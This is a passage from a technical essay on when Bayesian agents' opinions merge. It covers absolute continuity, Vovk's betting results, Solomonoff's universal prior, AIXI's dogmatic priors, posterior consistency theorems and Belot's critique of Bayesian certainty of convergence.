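If the coin is fair, d_n rises towards 1 while both agents' forecasts of the next toss approach 1/2. They disagree about whether the coin is exactly fair or only extremely close to it, and no finite number of tosses can resolve that. After 100 tosses, their forecasts of the next toss differ by about 0.03. If that toss decided a war, the gap would be far smaller than the 0.4 that would prevent a settlement.

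The agents who were certain of 0.30 and 0.75 also had a distance of 1, and for them it ruled out any settlement. A failure to merge can thus be disastrous or nearly harmless, and we can't tell which from d_n alone.

### Does rationality require absolute continuity?

Merging requires absolute continuity, so Bayesian agents can be sure of merging only if something guarantees that their priors are compatible. Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality does not guarantee this, although Savage's school hoped that rationality and shared evidence would be enough.

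They ask which measure a rational prior should be absolutely continuous with respect to. In general, no single measure can serve for all agents. For the coin, it would have to give positive probability to every long-run frequency that some agent might be certain of, and no measure can do that for more than countably many frequencies. It also would not be enough for both agents to be absolutely continuous with respect to some third measure. The agent who is certain that the long-run frequency is 0.30 and the agent who is certain that it is 0.75 both satisfy that condition if the third measure gives each of their views a probability of one half.

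When there are uncountably many possibilities, such as the infinite sequences of heads and tails, every agent must give probability 0 to some of them. This rules out the natural proposal that agents reserve probability 0 for the impossible, which several philosophers have favoured for its own sake. The axioms of probability also do not require two agents to give probability 0 to the same possibilities.

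Miller and Sanchirico made a similar point in a 1999 paper that Nielsen and Stewart quote. They suspected that absolute continuity became popular because it is plausible in finite or countable settings, and they warned against carrying that intuition over to uncountable ones. They also called the condition "difficult to interpret behaviorally". Kakutani's examples help show why. If one agent's means shrink like 2/√m and another's shrink like 2/m, we can adjust the early means so that both agents give identical forecasts of the first billion observations. But only one of them will merge with a third agent who expects a mean of 0 throughout.

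Other principles of good reasoning might require absolute continuity even though the axioms don't. One candidate is the Principal Principle, under which agents should match their probabilities to the objective chances where they know them. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this principle usually fixes only small parts of a prior, so there are still many ways for absolute continuity to fail.

The philosopher John Earman considered a different defence in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). On this view, "decisions on zero priors help to define scientific communities", and scientific inference is always relative to a community. Merging would then be a result about people who already belong to the same community. The sceptic and the optimist of the previous section fit this description because they share assumptions about the coin.

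Nielsen and Stewart object that if shared zeros are part of the definition of a community, no one can cite communities as evidence that people's priors are in fact compatible. Whether working scientists' priors are absolutely continuous with respect to one another is an empirical question, so we can't settle it by definition. Earman was himself sceptical about how much the merging theorems achieve. His suggestion also does little to help the argument about war, because it gives no reason to expect two rivals to belong to the same community.

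Absolute continuity is a poor measure of how much two agents disagree. It fails for the previous section's two forecasters, who differed only about one-in-a-million events, but it can hold between agents who give the same event probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. This counts against another suggestion, that a failure of absolute continuity marks a radical disagreement that one shouldn't expect evidence to resolve.

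Nielsen and Stewart conclude that the classic merging results are partly an artifact of a strong and poorly motivated assumption, because relaxing it even slightly changes the conclusion. This seems too harsh when δ is close to 1. In the one-in-a-million case, their own law implies that each forecaster gives merging a probability of 0.999999, so a small violation of absolute continuity only slightly reduces an agent's confidence in merging. The objection is stronger when δ is low or unknown, and rationality alone does not ensure that δ is high.

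They leave the defender of Bayesian methods with two options. One is to keep the Bayesian standard of rationality and give up the claim that sound method always allows investigators to resolve their disagreements through shared evidence. The other is to restrict the permissible priors, which requires a reason for the restriction. In the argument about war, premise 3 is therefore a substantive assumption about how two particular agents started out that doesn't follow from their being flawless reasoners. One possible restriction on priors is to consider only hypotheses that a computer could state. There are only countably many of these, so a single *universal prior* can give all of them positive weight.

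### Agreement about what counts as random

Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* gives a more intuitive account of what compatible agents have in common. She considers agents whose priors are computable, meaning a program can calculate the probability of any finite run of data to any accuracy. She shows that the opinions of such agents can merge if they agree on which infinite sequences are random.

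A sequence is *algorithmically random* relative to a measure if it has every property that the measure assigns probability 1 and that can be specified by computable means. For a fair coin, these properties include a long-run frequency of heads of 1/2. Without the restriction to computable means, no sequence of fair tosses would count as random, because for any sequence *x*, the property of differing from *x* has probability 1, and *x* lacks it.

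The best-known version is Per Martin-Löf's. A Martin-Löf test for P is a list of sets U₁, U₂, … such that a program can enumerate the finite runs of data that place a sequence in each set, and P assigns U_n a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. A sequence fails the test if it is in all of the sets, and it is random relative to P if it fails no test for P. If every sequence that is random relative to Q is also random relative to P, then Q ≪ P and the agents merge with Q-probability 1.

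The proof shows how a failure of absolute continuity would create a disagreement about randomness. Suppose some event has probability 0 under P but more than q under Q, where q is positive. For each n, a program can search for a finite collection of runs that together have probability less than 2⁻ⁿ under P but more than q under Q. The unions of all collections with n greater than m, one union for each m, form a Martin-Löf test for P. A sequence fails this test with Q-probability at least q. Since Q gives probability 1 to the sequences that are random relative to Q, at least one of them must fail the test and so is not random relative to P.

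The coin that might be exactly fair is an example of this. A typical sequence of fair tosses is random relative to Q, which gives positive probability to the coin being exactly fair, but not relative to P, which gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 1/2.

Random sequences are unpredictable from one toss to the next but must obey regularities in the long run, so Zaffora Blando interprets agreement about randomness as agreement about how uniform nature is on a large scale. This clarifies what agents must share under premise 3 but does not make the premise easier to satisfy. Agreement about Martin-Löf randomness implies absolute continuity, but some pairs of computable priors are absolutely continuous and still differ on which sequences count as random. The same is true of several other standard definitions of randomness. Her condition is therefore stricter than absolute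 continuity, which critics already consider too strong. An agent can reject another's view of nature's regularities without violating any rule of probability.

### Testing forecasters instead of comparing priors

Another response is to set aside the agents' priors and look at how their forecasts perform. The previous section described a betting version of merging for forecasts of the infinite future. An earlier paper, *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2018), considers only forecasts of the next observation. The forecasters need not be Bayesians or follow any fixed method.

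Each forecaster now faces its own gambler, called a sceptic, who starts with one unit of money and never risks more than it has. A sceptic who becomes infinitely rich has discredited the forecaster. Let ρ_n now be the affinity between the two forecasts of observation n. Vovk shows that the two sceptics can coordinate their bets so that, after n observations, the product of their fortunes is exactly

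1/(ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_n)².

Suppose one forecaster always gives heads a probability of 0.30, another always gives it 0.75, and a different sceptic bets against each, starting with 1 unit of money. The first sceptic's bet multiplies their money by 1.77 on heads and 0.67 on tails, and the second's by 0.71 on heads and 1.87 on tails. Each bet is fair at the odds its forecaster offers. Whichever way the coin lands, the product of the two fortunes grows by a factor of about 1.25. After 100 tosses it exceeds 7 billion, so at least one sceptic has multiplied their money more than 85,000 times. This holds for every sequence of tosses, without excluding a set of probability 0.

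In the limit, if the sum of the terms 1 − ρ_n, which also appears in Kakutani's theorem, is infinite, at least one sceptic can become infinitely rich. So if both forecasters withstand their sceptics, the sum must be finite, and their forecasts of the next observation converge. Vovk also proves that when the sum is finite, any success against the second forecaster can be turned into a success against the first.

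These results assume that the second forecaster never gives probability 0 to something the first considers possible at the next step, a condition Vovk calls "timidity". It is much weaker than absolute continuity, because it applies only to single observations, and only along the sequence that actually occurs. Vovk also proves a more complicated version of the results that doesn't assume timidity.

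When the forecasts come from two priors, Vovk's theorem yields a test for absolute continuity that Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev found in 1977. The test extends Kakutani's to agents who learn. If local absolute continuity holds, then Q ≪ P if and only if the sum of the terms 1 − ρ_n is finite with Q-probability 1.

If the coin that might be exactly fair is fair, the sum is infinite, and the gap between the agents' forecasts of the next toss shrinks only about as fast as 1/√n, like the means in Kakutani's singular case. A sceptic can exploit this by betting against the P-agent as though the coin were certainly fair. After 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, the sceptic would have multiplied its money by about 48. The P-agent therefore loses money by failing to merge, but only to an opponent who keeps betting for a very long time.

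Vovk's formula also limits how long two forecasters can disagree while both keep a good record. Suppose neither sceptic has ever multiplied its money by more than 100. The product of their fortunes is then at most 10,000, so forecasts as far apart as 0.30 and 0.75 can continue for at most 40 tosses. For forecasts of the next observation, such a record can replace premise 3 without any assumption about the agents' priors, though someone must have made the bets or at least calculated what they would have earned.

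## Universal priors as common ground

Premise 3 might hold for very capable agents, even though rationality alone does not guarantee it. An agent with enough computing power has little reason to exclude any hypothesis in advance, so it could adopt a universal prior, which gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Two such agents might weigh the hypotheses very differently but still rule out the same events. In that case, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem would apply to them in both directions.

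Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal prior in 1964. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, contrasts it with the "Bayesian establishment view" that no prior is universal, because every prior expresses assumptions that suit only some circumstances.

### Solomonoff's prior

Let the data be a sequence of bits, and let ν(x) be the probability, under a hypothesis ν, that the data begin with the finite run x. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. Solomonoff's prior weights each hypothesis by 2 to the minus this length:

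M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

A hypothesis with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight. The weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. The weight of a k-bit program, 2^(−k), is the probability that a series of fair coin tosses starts with that program. Since the series can start with at most one program, these probabilities cannot total more than 1.

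The sum includes some programs that stop producing output after finitely many bits. No program can identify all of them in advance, so the standard version of the prior keeps them. As a result, M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x). A function that allows this shortfall is called a *semimeasure*.

Since no term in the sum is negative, the whole sum is at least as large as any one term. So for every computable probability measure μ and every run x,

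M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x).

This property is called *dominance*. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem requires a proper probability measure, so we first have to convert M into one. *Solomonoff normalisation* does this by dividing the probabilities of the two possible next bits by their sum at every step. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), includes a short proof that this doesn't lower the probability of any run, so the inequality also holds for the normalised prior, M_norm.

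Dominance implies that μ is absolutely continuous with respect to M_norm, written μ ≪ M_norm. Suppose M_norm gives some event probability 0. For any ε > 0, we can cover the event with finite runs whose total probability under M_norm is below ε. By dominance, their total probability under μ is below 2^(K(μ)) ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, μ also gives the event probability 0. The opinions of an agent with this prior therefore merge with any computable truth μ, with μ-probability 1.

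The agent who was certain that a coin's bias was 0.30 and the agent who was certain that it was 0.75 could never learn from each other's successful predictions. Both biases can be computed by short programs, so the opinions of an agent with Solomonoff's prior would merge with those of whichever agent was right.

### Two programming languages

K depends on the programming language, but any general-purpose language can run programs in another with the help of an interpreter. Suppose one agent uses language U and has the prior M_U, another uses V and has the prior M_V, and an interpreter for V written in U is c bits long. Putting the interpreter in front of a V-program turns it into a U-program that is c bits longer and has the same output. Each V-program therefore contributes at least 2^(−c) times as much to M_U as it does to M_V, if we take M(x) to be the probability that the machine's output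 begins with x when its input is random bits. (This was Solomonoff's own picture, and it is equivalent to the weighted sum up to a constant factor.) So

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) M_V(x),

and an interpreter in the other direction gives the reverse inequality with its own constant.

This doesn't quite show that the two agents expect to merge, because the inequality compares their priors before normalisation. Normalising multiplies M(x) by a factor that corrects for every gap along the run x. On some sequences that factor grows without limit. It need not grow equally fast in both languages, so one normalised prior may not dominate the other.

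The agents do merge if the data come from a computable μ, because each normalised prior then merges with μ, and the distance between the agents is at most the sum of their distances from μ. Péter Gács's *measure mixture*, described in Leike's thesis, avoids the problem by normalising differently. It drops the contribution of every program that eventually stops producing output, then multiplies what remains by a single constant to get a probability measure. The inequalities between U and V therefore still hold, with different constants.

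An even simpler prior averages over only the computable probability measures, with any positive weights. If one such average gives an event probability 0, then every computable measure does too, and so does every other such average. Any two such averages are therefore absolutely continuous with respect to each other.

That last argument doesn't involve program length. Solomonoff's prior favours short programs, and its admirers often present it as a foundation for Occam's razor. Sterkenburg objects that the prior is reliable because of its dominance, and that it isn't clear what simplicity adds. This helps the reply about merging, since the agents need to consider the same range of hypotheses but don't need to agree about which are simple.

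### How large the constant can be

Agents whose beliefs merge in the limit can still disagree for a very long time. Suppose that in a language V, a program that starts with 1 outputs the rest of its input, and a program that starts with 1,000 zeros runs the rest as U-code. All other programs do nothing. When the input is random, the first kind of program produces fair coin tosses. V can express everything that U can, so M_V is universal, but the V-agent starts with odds of 2^999 to 1 that the data are fair coin tosses.

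Suppose the coin actually lands heads 95 per cent of the time. Each toss then provides, on average, about 0.71 bits of evidence that the coin has this bias rather than being fair, so the V-agent keeps giving heads a probability of about 0.5 for some 1,400 tosses. If U describes biased coins briefly, the U-agent's probability will be close to 0.95 long before that. If a war between them depends on the next toss and the U-agent wins on heads, this gap of about 0.45 is again too large for them to reach a settlement.

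A thousand bits is only about 125 characters of text, and we could replace the 1,000 zeros with a million. Leike concludes in his thesis that the constant can be too large for any finite-time guarantee that is independent of the language. Sterkenburg notes that the probabilities two universal priors assign to a given sequence can differ by any ratio. Premise 5 therefore needs some reason to think that the agents' languages are similar, in addition to the fact that both are universal.

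### Agents that can only approximate

No computer can calculate M exactly, and Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic shows that no computable prior can replace it. Let Q be any computable prior. As in the earlier argument that no prior weakly merges with every process, let z be a sequence in which Q gives each successive bit a probability of at most 1/2. A program can construct z one bit at a time, so z is computable. Q gives the first n bits of z a probability of at most 2^(−n), so it gives the whole sequence probability 0.

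We can turn this into a lasting disagreement between two computable agents. Let P give probability 1/2 to the opinion Q and 1/2 to the hypothesis that the data are z. Then Q ≪ P, so the Q-agent is certain that their forecasts will merge, but the P-agent gives merging a probability of 1/2. If the data are z, the P-agent's odds on z are more than 1,000 to 1 after ten bits. From then on it gives each next bit a probability above 0.999, while the Q-agent never gives it more than 0.5, so their forecasts stay at least 0.499 apart forever. More computing power would let the Q-agent adopt a broader prior, but we could then construct a new z for that prior.

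A program can approximate M(x) from below, with estimates that only rise. But an agent's forecasts are ratios of such values, so estimates of a forecast can rise or fall, and no program can always determine how far off they are. An agent that has to act must stop calculating at some point. Sterkenburg points out that if it uses a computable rule to decide when to stop, its forecasts are computable, and Putnam's argument applies to them.

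Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that two standard defences of Solomonoff prediction conflict. Defenders answer the objection that the prior depends on a choice of language by saying that different universal priors converge, and the objection that it is uncomputable by saying that computable approximations exist. But the approximations do not always converge, so an agent that relies on the second defence can't assume that the first holds.

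Computable agents can still merge if they have enough in common. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) shows that if a data sequence is algorithmically random with respect to a measure ν, meaning that it satisfies all of ν's effective statistical laws, then every computable measure that starts sufficiently close to ν merges weakly with ν. But starting close is a substantive shared assumption, and the universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

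Another option is the *speed prior*, a computable variant of Solomonoff's prior that also penalizes slow programs. If a program can estimate the true probabilities in polynomial time (roughly, without the work growing explosively as the data get longer), the speed prior's forecasts of the next few bits become accurate in all but a vanishing fraction of steps. In an example from Leike's thesis, a learner meets this standard on a sequence consisting entirely of ones by predicting each 1 with certainty, except at ever rarer steps where it gives the next 1 a probability of only 1/2. Two rivals who meet this standard will nearly always agree about the near future, but they could still disagree when they must choose between war and a settlement.

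### Agents that choose their own observations

The agents so far have only observed, but an agent that acts also decides which evidence it gets, and then the choice of language can do permanent damage. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that has a universal prior over computable environments and takes the actions that maximize its expected reward. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not, in general, of those it never tries.

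Their *dogmatic prior* exploits this. Take any computable policy, such as never opening talks with a rival, and let ξ be an ordinary universal prior. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy, and gives it a reward of 0 forever once it departs from the policy. The new prior is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small number, say 0.01. This prior is still universal, because it gives positive weight to everything that ξ does. As long as the agent avoids talks, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative weights, and the agent remains 99 per cent sure that talks would be ruinous. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so it expects less than 0.01 from opening talks. It will therefore avoid them unless its prospects without talks also fall to about 0.01.

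Suppose that the rival has the prior ξ and sees the same history. The two agree about everything that will happen if nobody opens talks, but they may disagree forever about what talks would lead to. Premise 2 fails, because the evidence they share doesn't bear on what they disagree about. Premise 3 is not the problem, since neither has ruled out anything computable.

Leike and Hutter also constructed an *indifference prior*, under which an agent with a fixed lifespan considers all its possible policies equally good. They admit that the language behind it is unnatural, since its shortest program is longer than the agent's life. One could try to exclude such languages by requiring a natural one, but there is no accepted definition of a natural universal language. A more practical remedy is to make the agent explore, so that it sometimes tries actions that look bad under its prior. The dogmatic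 agent would then eventually open talks, even though it considers doing so a terrible risk.

### Worlds that no program describes

Dominance holds only for computable truths. If a coin's bias is a number r that no program can calculate, M gives probability 0 to a long-run frequency of exactly r, so an agent with Solomonoff's prior never fully merges with the truth. This restriction looks severe because most real numbers are uncomputable.

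The restriction matters little for coins. The opinion that all biases are equally likely is computable, so two universal priors merge with it, and therefore with each other, for every bias r outside a set of total length 0. Both agents' forecasts of the next toss then converge to r. The restriction matters more when the pattern is uncomputable, as it can be in a world that contains another agent with Solomonoff's prior.

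It is hard to tell whether our world is computable. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that, as far as he knew, nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". One can reply that agents should aim only to do as well as every computable predictor. An uncomputable mixture of all computable predictors achieves this, but by Putnam's argument no computable predictor does.

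### Trained models as approximations

Solomonoff induction has recently returned to discussions of deep learning. Sterkenburg cites six works from 2024 and 2025 that use it to help explain how trained networks succeed. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, start from the fact that computable functions can approximate M increasingly well. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues instead that language models compress data with some loss of information and do not estimate Solomonoff's prior.

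Even if Wan and Mei are right, merging does not follow. A trained model with fixed weights is one computable predictor, and a single approximation in a series need not share the properties of the limit. For any such model, Putnam's construction yields a computable sequence that it never learns to predict. Two models could both come close to M on ordinary text and still differ about a pattern absent from both models' training data. Applying the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to them would require a lower bound, like the dominance inequality, on the probability each model gives to patterns to which the other gives non-negligible probability. Low average error on text does not provide that bound, because a model can achieve it while giving almost no probability to some patterns.

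## Convergence to the truth, and by whose probability

Dominance guarantees that an agent with Solomonoff's prior learns any computable truth. Ordinary statistical models lack this guarantee because they usually contain uncountably many hypotheses, and a typical prior gives each one probability 0. Premise 4 of the argument about war is meant to ensure that agents agree on the truth and not merely with each other, so it matters whether a Bayesian can learn the truth in such a model.

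### Consistency without merging

Suppose the observations are independent draws from a distribution with an unknown parameter θ, such as a coin's bias. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, call a prior consistent at θ if, when θ generates the data, the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of θ goes to 1 with probability 1. This last probability is calculated from θ, whatever probability the agent gives to its own convergence. They call a prior consistent, without qualification, if this holds for every θ in the model.

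Two agents can both be consistent and never merge. Suppose the first considers all biases of a coin between 0 and 1 equally likely, while the second gives positive probability to every rational bias and none to the irrational ones. Both are consistent at every bias, so their forecasts of the next toss approach each other. But the first is certain that the long-run frequency of heads is irrational, and the second is certain that it is rational, so d_n is 1 after every toss.

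### Doob's theorem

In the late 1940s Joseph Doob proved that if different parameters always give the data different distributions, then any prior is consistent at every θ outside some set to which that same prior gives probability 0.

In the proof, nature draws θ from the agent's prior and then draws the data from the distribution with parameter θ. For any bounded continuous function g, the agent's expected value for g(θ) is a martingale, and by Lévy's theorem it converges to the expected value given the whole infinite sequence of observations. That sequence determines θ, because by the law of large numbers its long-run averages determine the distribution that produced it. The agent's expected value therefore converges to g(θ). Repeating the argument for a suitable countable list of functions shows that the posterior concentrates on θ. This convergence has probability 1 when nature draws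 θ from the prior, so the parameters at which it might fail have prior probability 0.

The argument works only if the data can distinguish the parameters. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, describes an agent who watches a coin being tossed and must work out both which way it is biased and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses reveal the bias but not the denomination, as the agent expects.

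Even when the data do distinguish the parameters, the exceptional set can be enormous. Barron, Schervish and Wasserman (1999), in *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems*, point out that Doob's theorem covers a prior that puts all its probability on a single distribution, although such a prior is consistent only at that distribution. For example, an agent certain that a coin's bias is 0.30 assigns probability one to holding the right opinion, but it will never reach the right opinion if the bias is anything else.

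### Which truths an agent can find

According to Diaconis and Freedman, in smooth models with finitely many unknown quantities, a prior is consistent at θ if and only if θ is in its support, meaning that every neighbourhood of θ has positive prior probability. The exceptional set is therefore everything outside the support. A uniform prior over a coin's bias has every bias in its support, although it gives each one probability 0. The agents in the first section considered only biases of one quarter and three quarters, so the fair coin was outside the support of their priors.

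The condition is necessary because conditioning can't raise a probability of 0. To see why it is also sufficient for a coin, suppose the true bias is 0.65. An agent gives a probability of only one in a million to biases between 0.64 and 0.66, and the rest to biases of at most 1/2. On each toss, the log-likelihood of a bias of 1/2 is on average about 0.046 lower than that of the true bias. This average difference is the KL divergence. It is larger for biases below 1/2, and at most about 0.0002 for biases between 0.64 and 0.66. The odds in favour of the interval therefore grow exponentially, and they reach about even after roughly 300 tosses.

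In models with infinitely many unknown quantities, such as the set of all densities on a line, a prior can have the truth in its support and still lead the agent to a wrong answer. Lorraine Schwartz gave sufficient conditions for success in 1965:

- For every ε > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the distributions whose KL divergence from the truth is less than ε.
- For every neighbourhood U of the truth, there are tests that use n observations to decide between the truth and the distributions outside U. As n grows, the probability of wrongly rejecting the truth goes to 0, and so does the largest probability of wrongly accepting it when the data come from outside U.

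If both conditions hold, the posterior probability of U goes to 1 with probability 1 under the true distribution. The posterior probability of everything outside U is a fraction whose denominator is the likelihood, divided by the likelihood of the truth and averaged over the prior, and whose numerator is the part of that average that comes from outside U. The tests make the numerator shrink exponentially, and the condition on KL neighbourhoods prevents the denominator from doing so, so the fraction goes to 0.

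The strength of the conclusion depends on what counts as a neighbourhood. A *weak neighbourhood* contains the distributions that give nearly the same expected values as the truth for some finite list of bounded continuous quantities. The tests always exist for weak neighbourhoods, so only the condition on KL divergence remains to be checked. But as Barron and colleagues note, weak neighbourhoods include distributions that don't resemble the truth in any practical sense.

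For example, divide the interval from 0 to 1 into a million equal strips and consider a density that is 2 on every other strip and 0 elsewhere. This density is very close to the uniform density in the weak sense, but the probability that the next observation falls in an occupied strip is 1 under this density and 1/2 under the uniform one. If the outcome of a war depended on that event, the gap of 1/2 would exceed the 0.4 that rules out a settlement.

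Barron and colleagues therefore prove convergence in Hellinger distance, √(2 − 2ρ), where ρ is the affinity from Kakutani's theorem. Convergence in this distance is equivalent to convergence in total variation. They keep Schwartz's condition on KL divergence and also limit how much prior probability goes to very rough densities. Without that limit, the prior may give substantial probability, for too many data sequences, to densities that jump up around each observed value and drop just beside it. Such densities fit the observed data extremely well without being close to the truth.

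Stated exactly, the added condition requires a set of densities F_n for each distance ε and sample size n. The prior probability outside F_n must shrink exponentially in n, and a limited number of *upper brackets* must cover F_n. Each upper bracket is a function that lies on or above every density in its group and has a total area of at most 1 + δ. A convenient choice is δ = ε²/16 with at most e^(nε²/5) brackets. The proof uses each bracket to bound the likelihood of all the densities in its group at once, and the limit on the number of brackets keeps the sum of these bounds small.

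Under these conditions, the agent's forecast of the next observation also converges to the truth in total variation. If two agents' priors both satisfy the conditions, their forecasts must approach each other, with probability 1 under the true distribution. This result doesn't require comparing the priors with each other, so premise 3 is unnecessary for forecasts of the next observation. Instead, each prior must give enough weight to the neighbourhood of the truth, and the observations must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, which poorly describes a rival who adapts.

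### Consistency as a form of agreement

Subjective Bayesians such as Savage reject the idea of an objectively true parameter, so it isn't obvious why they should care about consistency. Diaconis and Freedman give them a reason by proving that consistency is equivalent to a statement about opinions alone.

Their theorem uses a looser standard than merging. After n observations, the two agents' forecasts of the whole future are P_n and Q_n. These forecasts *merge weak-star* if R(P_n, Q_n) goes to 0 for every function R that is continuous in the weak topology and equals 0 whenever its two arguments are the same. When each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, weak-star merging implies weak merging.

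Suppose that the map from parameters to distributions is one-to-one and continuous and has a continuous inverse. The theorem is then:

The P-agent's prior over the parameters is consistent if and only if every Q-agent with a different prior over the same parameters assigns probability 1 to P_n and Q_n merging weak-star.

(For data that have probability 0 under the P-agent's prior, Bayes' rule may not fix a unique posterior. The theorem then concerns a particular choice of posteriors.)

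If the P-agent's prior is consistent, its posterior converges to the true θ, whatever θ is, so the Q-agent is certain that this will happen. By Doob's theorem, the Q-agent is also certain that its own posterior will converge to θ. The two agents' forecasts then approach those given by the same θ, and so approach each other. Conversely, suppose the P-agent's forecasts merge with those of every Q-agent. If a Q-agent is certain of one particular θ, its forecasts never change, so the P-agent must be learning θ. This holds for every θ, so the P-agent's prior is consistent.

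Unlike the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, this result does not require absolute continuity. It therefore covers the agents who disagree about whether a coin's bias is rational, as well as pairs of *Dirichlet priors*, which are a standard choice for models of unknown distributions and are usually mutually singular. But the Q-agent must share the model. An agent who suspects that the coin changes over time has no prior over the same parameters, and the theorem gives it no reason to expect agreement.

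### Are Bayesians only certain of their own success?

Belot cites critics, including Clark Glymour in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) and Earman in *Bayes or Bust?*, who downplay the convergence theorems. In their view, the theorems show only that Bayesians are certain their opinions will converge to the truth, which doesn't guarantee convergence.

This is a fair description of Doob's theorem, and a similar point applies to the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. It doesn't fit the results of Schwartz or of Barron and colleagues, because their conclusions hold with probability 1 under the true distribution. But those results require an assumption about the truth, and an agent that doubts the assumption can't remove the doubt by consulting its own prior.

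Belot goes further than the earlier critics and argues that the agent's certainty that it will converge to the truth is itself a defect, because it rules out reasonable modesty. In his cases, an agent sees a sequence of bits one at a time and must say whether the whole sequence has some property, such as being periodic, that no finite number of bits can settle.

The coin from the discussion of countable additivity, which may at some point start to land 0 every time, is an example. Suppose an agent assigns probability 1/2 to such a change and has the ordinary prior over when it happens: 1/2 for the first toss, 1/4 for the second and so on. The question is whether 1 will appear only finitely often. Once a 1 has appeared, Bayes' rule makes "yes" more probable than "no" exactly when the zeros since the last 1 outnumber all the tosses up to and including that 1.

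Suppose the coin lands 1 on tosses 1, 4, 10, 22, 46 and so on, with each run of 0s between them just long enough to mislead the agent.

| Tosses seen | Latest tosses | Probability that 1 appears only finitely often |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | two zeros | 0.58 |
| 4 | a 1 | 0.06 |
| 9 | five zeros | 0.57 |
| 10 | a 1 | 0.001 |
| 21 | eleven zeros | 0.57 |

The correct answer is "no", but the agent never stops changing its mind. It also forecasts the next toss poorly, giving a 1 a probability of nearly one half for most of each long run of zeros, even though 1s are becoming ever rarer. A rival who had spotted the pattern could disagree with it by more than enough to rule out a settlement.

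The agent is certain that no such thing will happen. This is sensible on its own assumptions, because if the coin is fair, the expected number of 1s followed by a long enough run of zeros is only 1/4. Belot complains that such failures are rare only according to the agent's own prior. He uses a topological notion of size, which one can explain with a game. Two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns adding a finite block of bits. A set of sequences is *meagre*, or topologically small, if the second player has a strategy that always keeps the resulting sequence out of the set. Belot calls a property typical if the sequences that lack it form a meagre set.

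In the example, the second player can on every turn add a long run of zeros followed by a 1, so the sequences on which the agent succeeds form a meagre set and failure is typical. Belot proves that the same holds for every prior that is *open-minded* about such a question, meaning that no finite run of data settles the agent's opinion for good. An agent whose prior isn't open-minded still fails on infinitely many sequences, and every finite run of data is the beginning of one of them.

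Belot acknowledges that non-Bayesian methods have the same difficulty. But someone who uses such a method can think it the best available and still allow some chance that it will fail, whereas a Bayesian with a prior for these questions must give failure a probability of 0.

Declaring open-minded priors irrational doesn't avoid the problem, because Belot gives a case that affects every prior. A Bayesian who forecasts snow each day is certain that the forecasts will match the frequency of snow in the long run, both on days when the forecast is at least 0.5 and on days when it is lower. But on typical sequences they don't match, because there are long stretches in which it snows exactly when the forecast is below 0.5.

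### Three replies

The first line of reply is an objection to the topological measure. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, by Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, attributes two standards of modesty to Belot: an agent should not give probability 1 to a meagre set, and it should give every meagre set probability 0. The fair-coin measure violates both, because it gives probability 1 to the set of sequences in which the frequency of heads approaches 1/2, and that set is meagre. In a topologically typical sequence, the frequency keeps returning arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. An agent that met the second, more demanding standard would therefore be certain of these swings before seeing any data, and would remain certain whatever data it saw.

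This is a strong objection to treating topologically large sets as probable. But the complaint that a Bayesian can't admit any chance of failure remains, because it can be stated without topology. In *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, Nielsen and Stewart also argue that Belot doesn't endorse the two standards and that a better version of his argument is available. *Pride and Probability* identifies several classes of problem in which Bayesian convergence to the truth is topologically typical, though every sufficiently complex class contains problems in which it is not.

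Cisewski and colleagues propose to judge investigators' modesty by whether they let shared evidence settle their disputes, and they use the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to explain how it can. Continued disagreement after new evidence can be a sign of an immodest prior, but it doesn't show whose prior is at fault. Since rationality doesn't guarantee absolute continuity, two agents may fail this standard without either having made a mistake.

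In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, Huttegger objects to relying on infinite sequences. If a prior gives every finite run of data positive probability, then any finite run that begins a sequence on which the agent fails also begins one on which it succeeds, so no amount of evidence can show which kind of sequence the agent is in. Huttegger therefore recommends using the *measure algebra*, which treats two events as the same if they differ only by a set of probability 0. The set of sequences on which the agent fails then counts as the empty event, and convergence to the truth holds without exception.

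He is right that an agent can't observe its own failure on an infinite question, but the misled agent in the table makes bad forecasts that it and others can observe at finite times. The measure algebra also depends on the prior, as Huttegger acknowledges. An agent certain that a coin is fair would identify "the long-run frequency of heads is 1/2" with the event that always happens, while an agent certain that the bias is 0.75 would identify it with the event that never happens. The framework therefore removes failures from each agent's own view without giving either agent any assurance about the other.

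Adam Elga's reply is to give up countable additivity, which the convergence theorems assume. As Huttegger reports, Elga showed that an agent whose probabilities are only finitely additive can be certain that it will not converge to the truth. The original P-agent in the changing-coin example is a milder case. It gave every particular date probability 0, and it knows in advance that its probability for infinitely many 1s will stay at 1/2, so it knows it will never find the answer.

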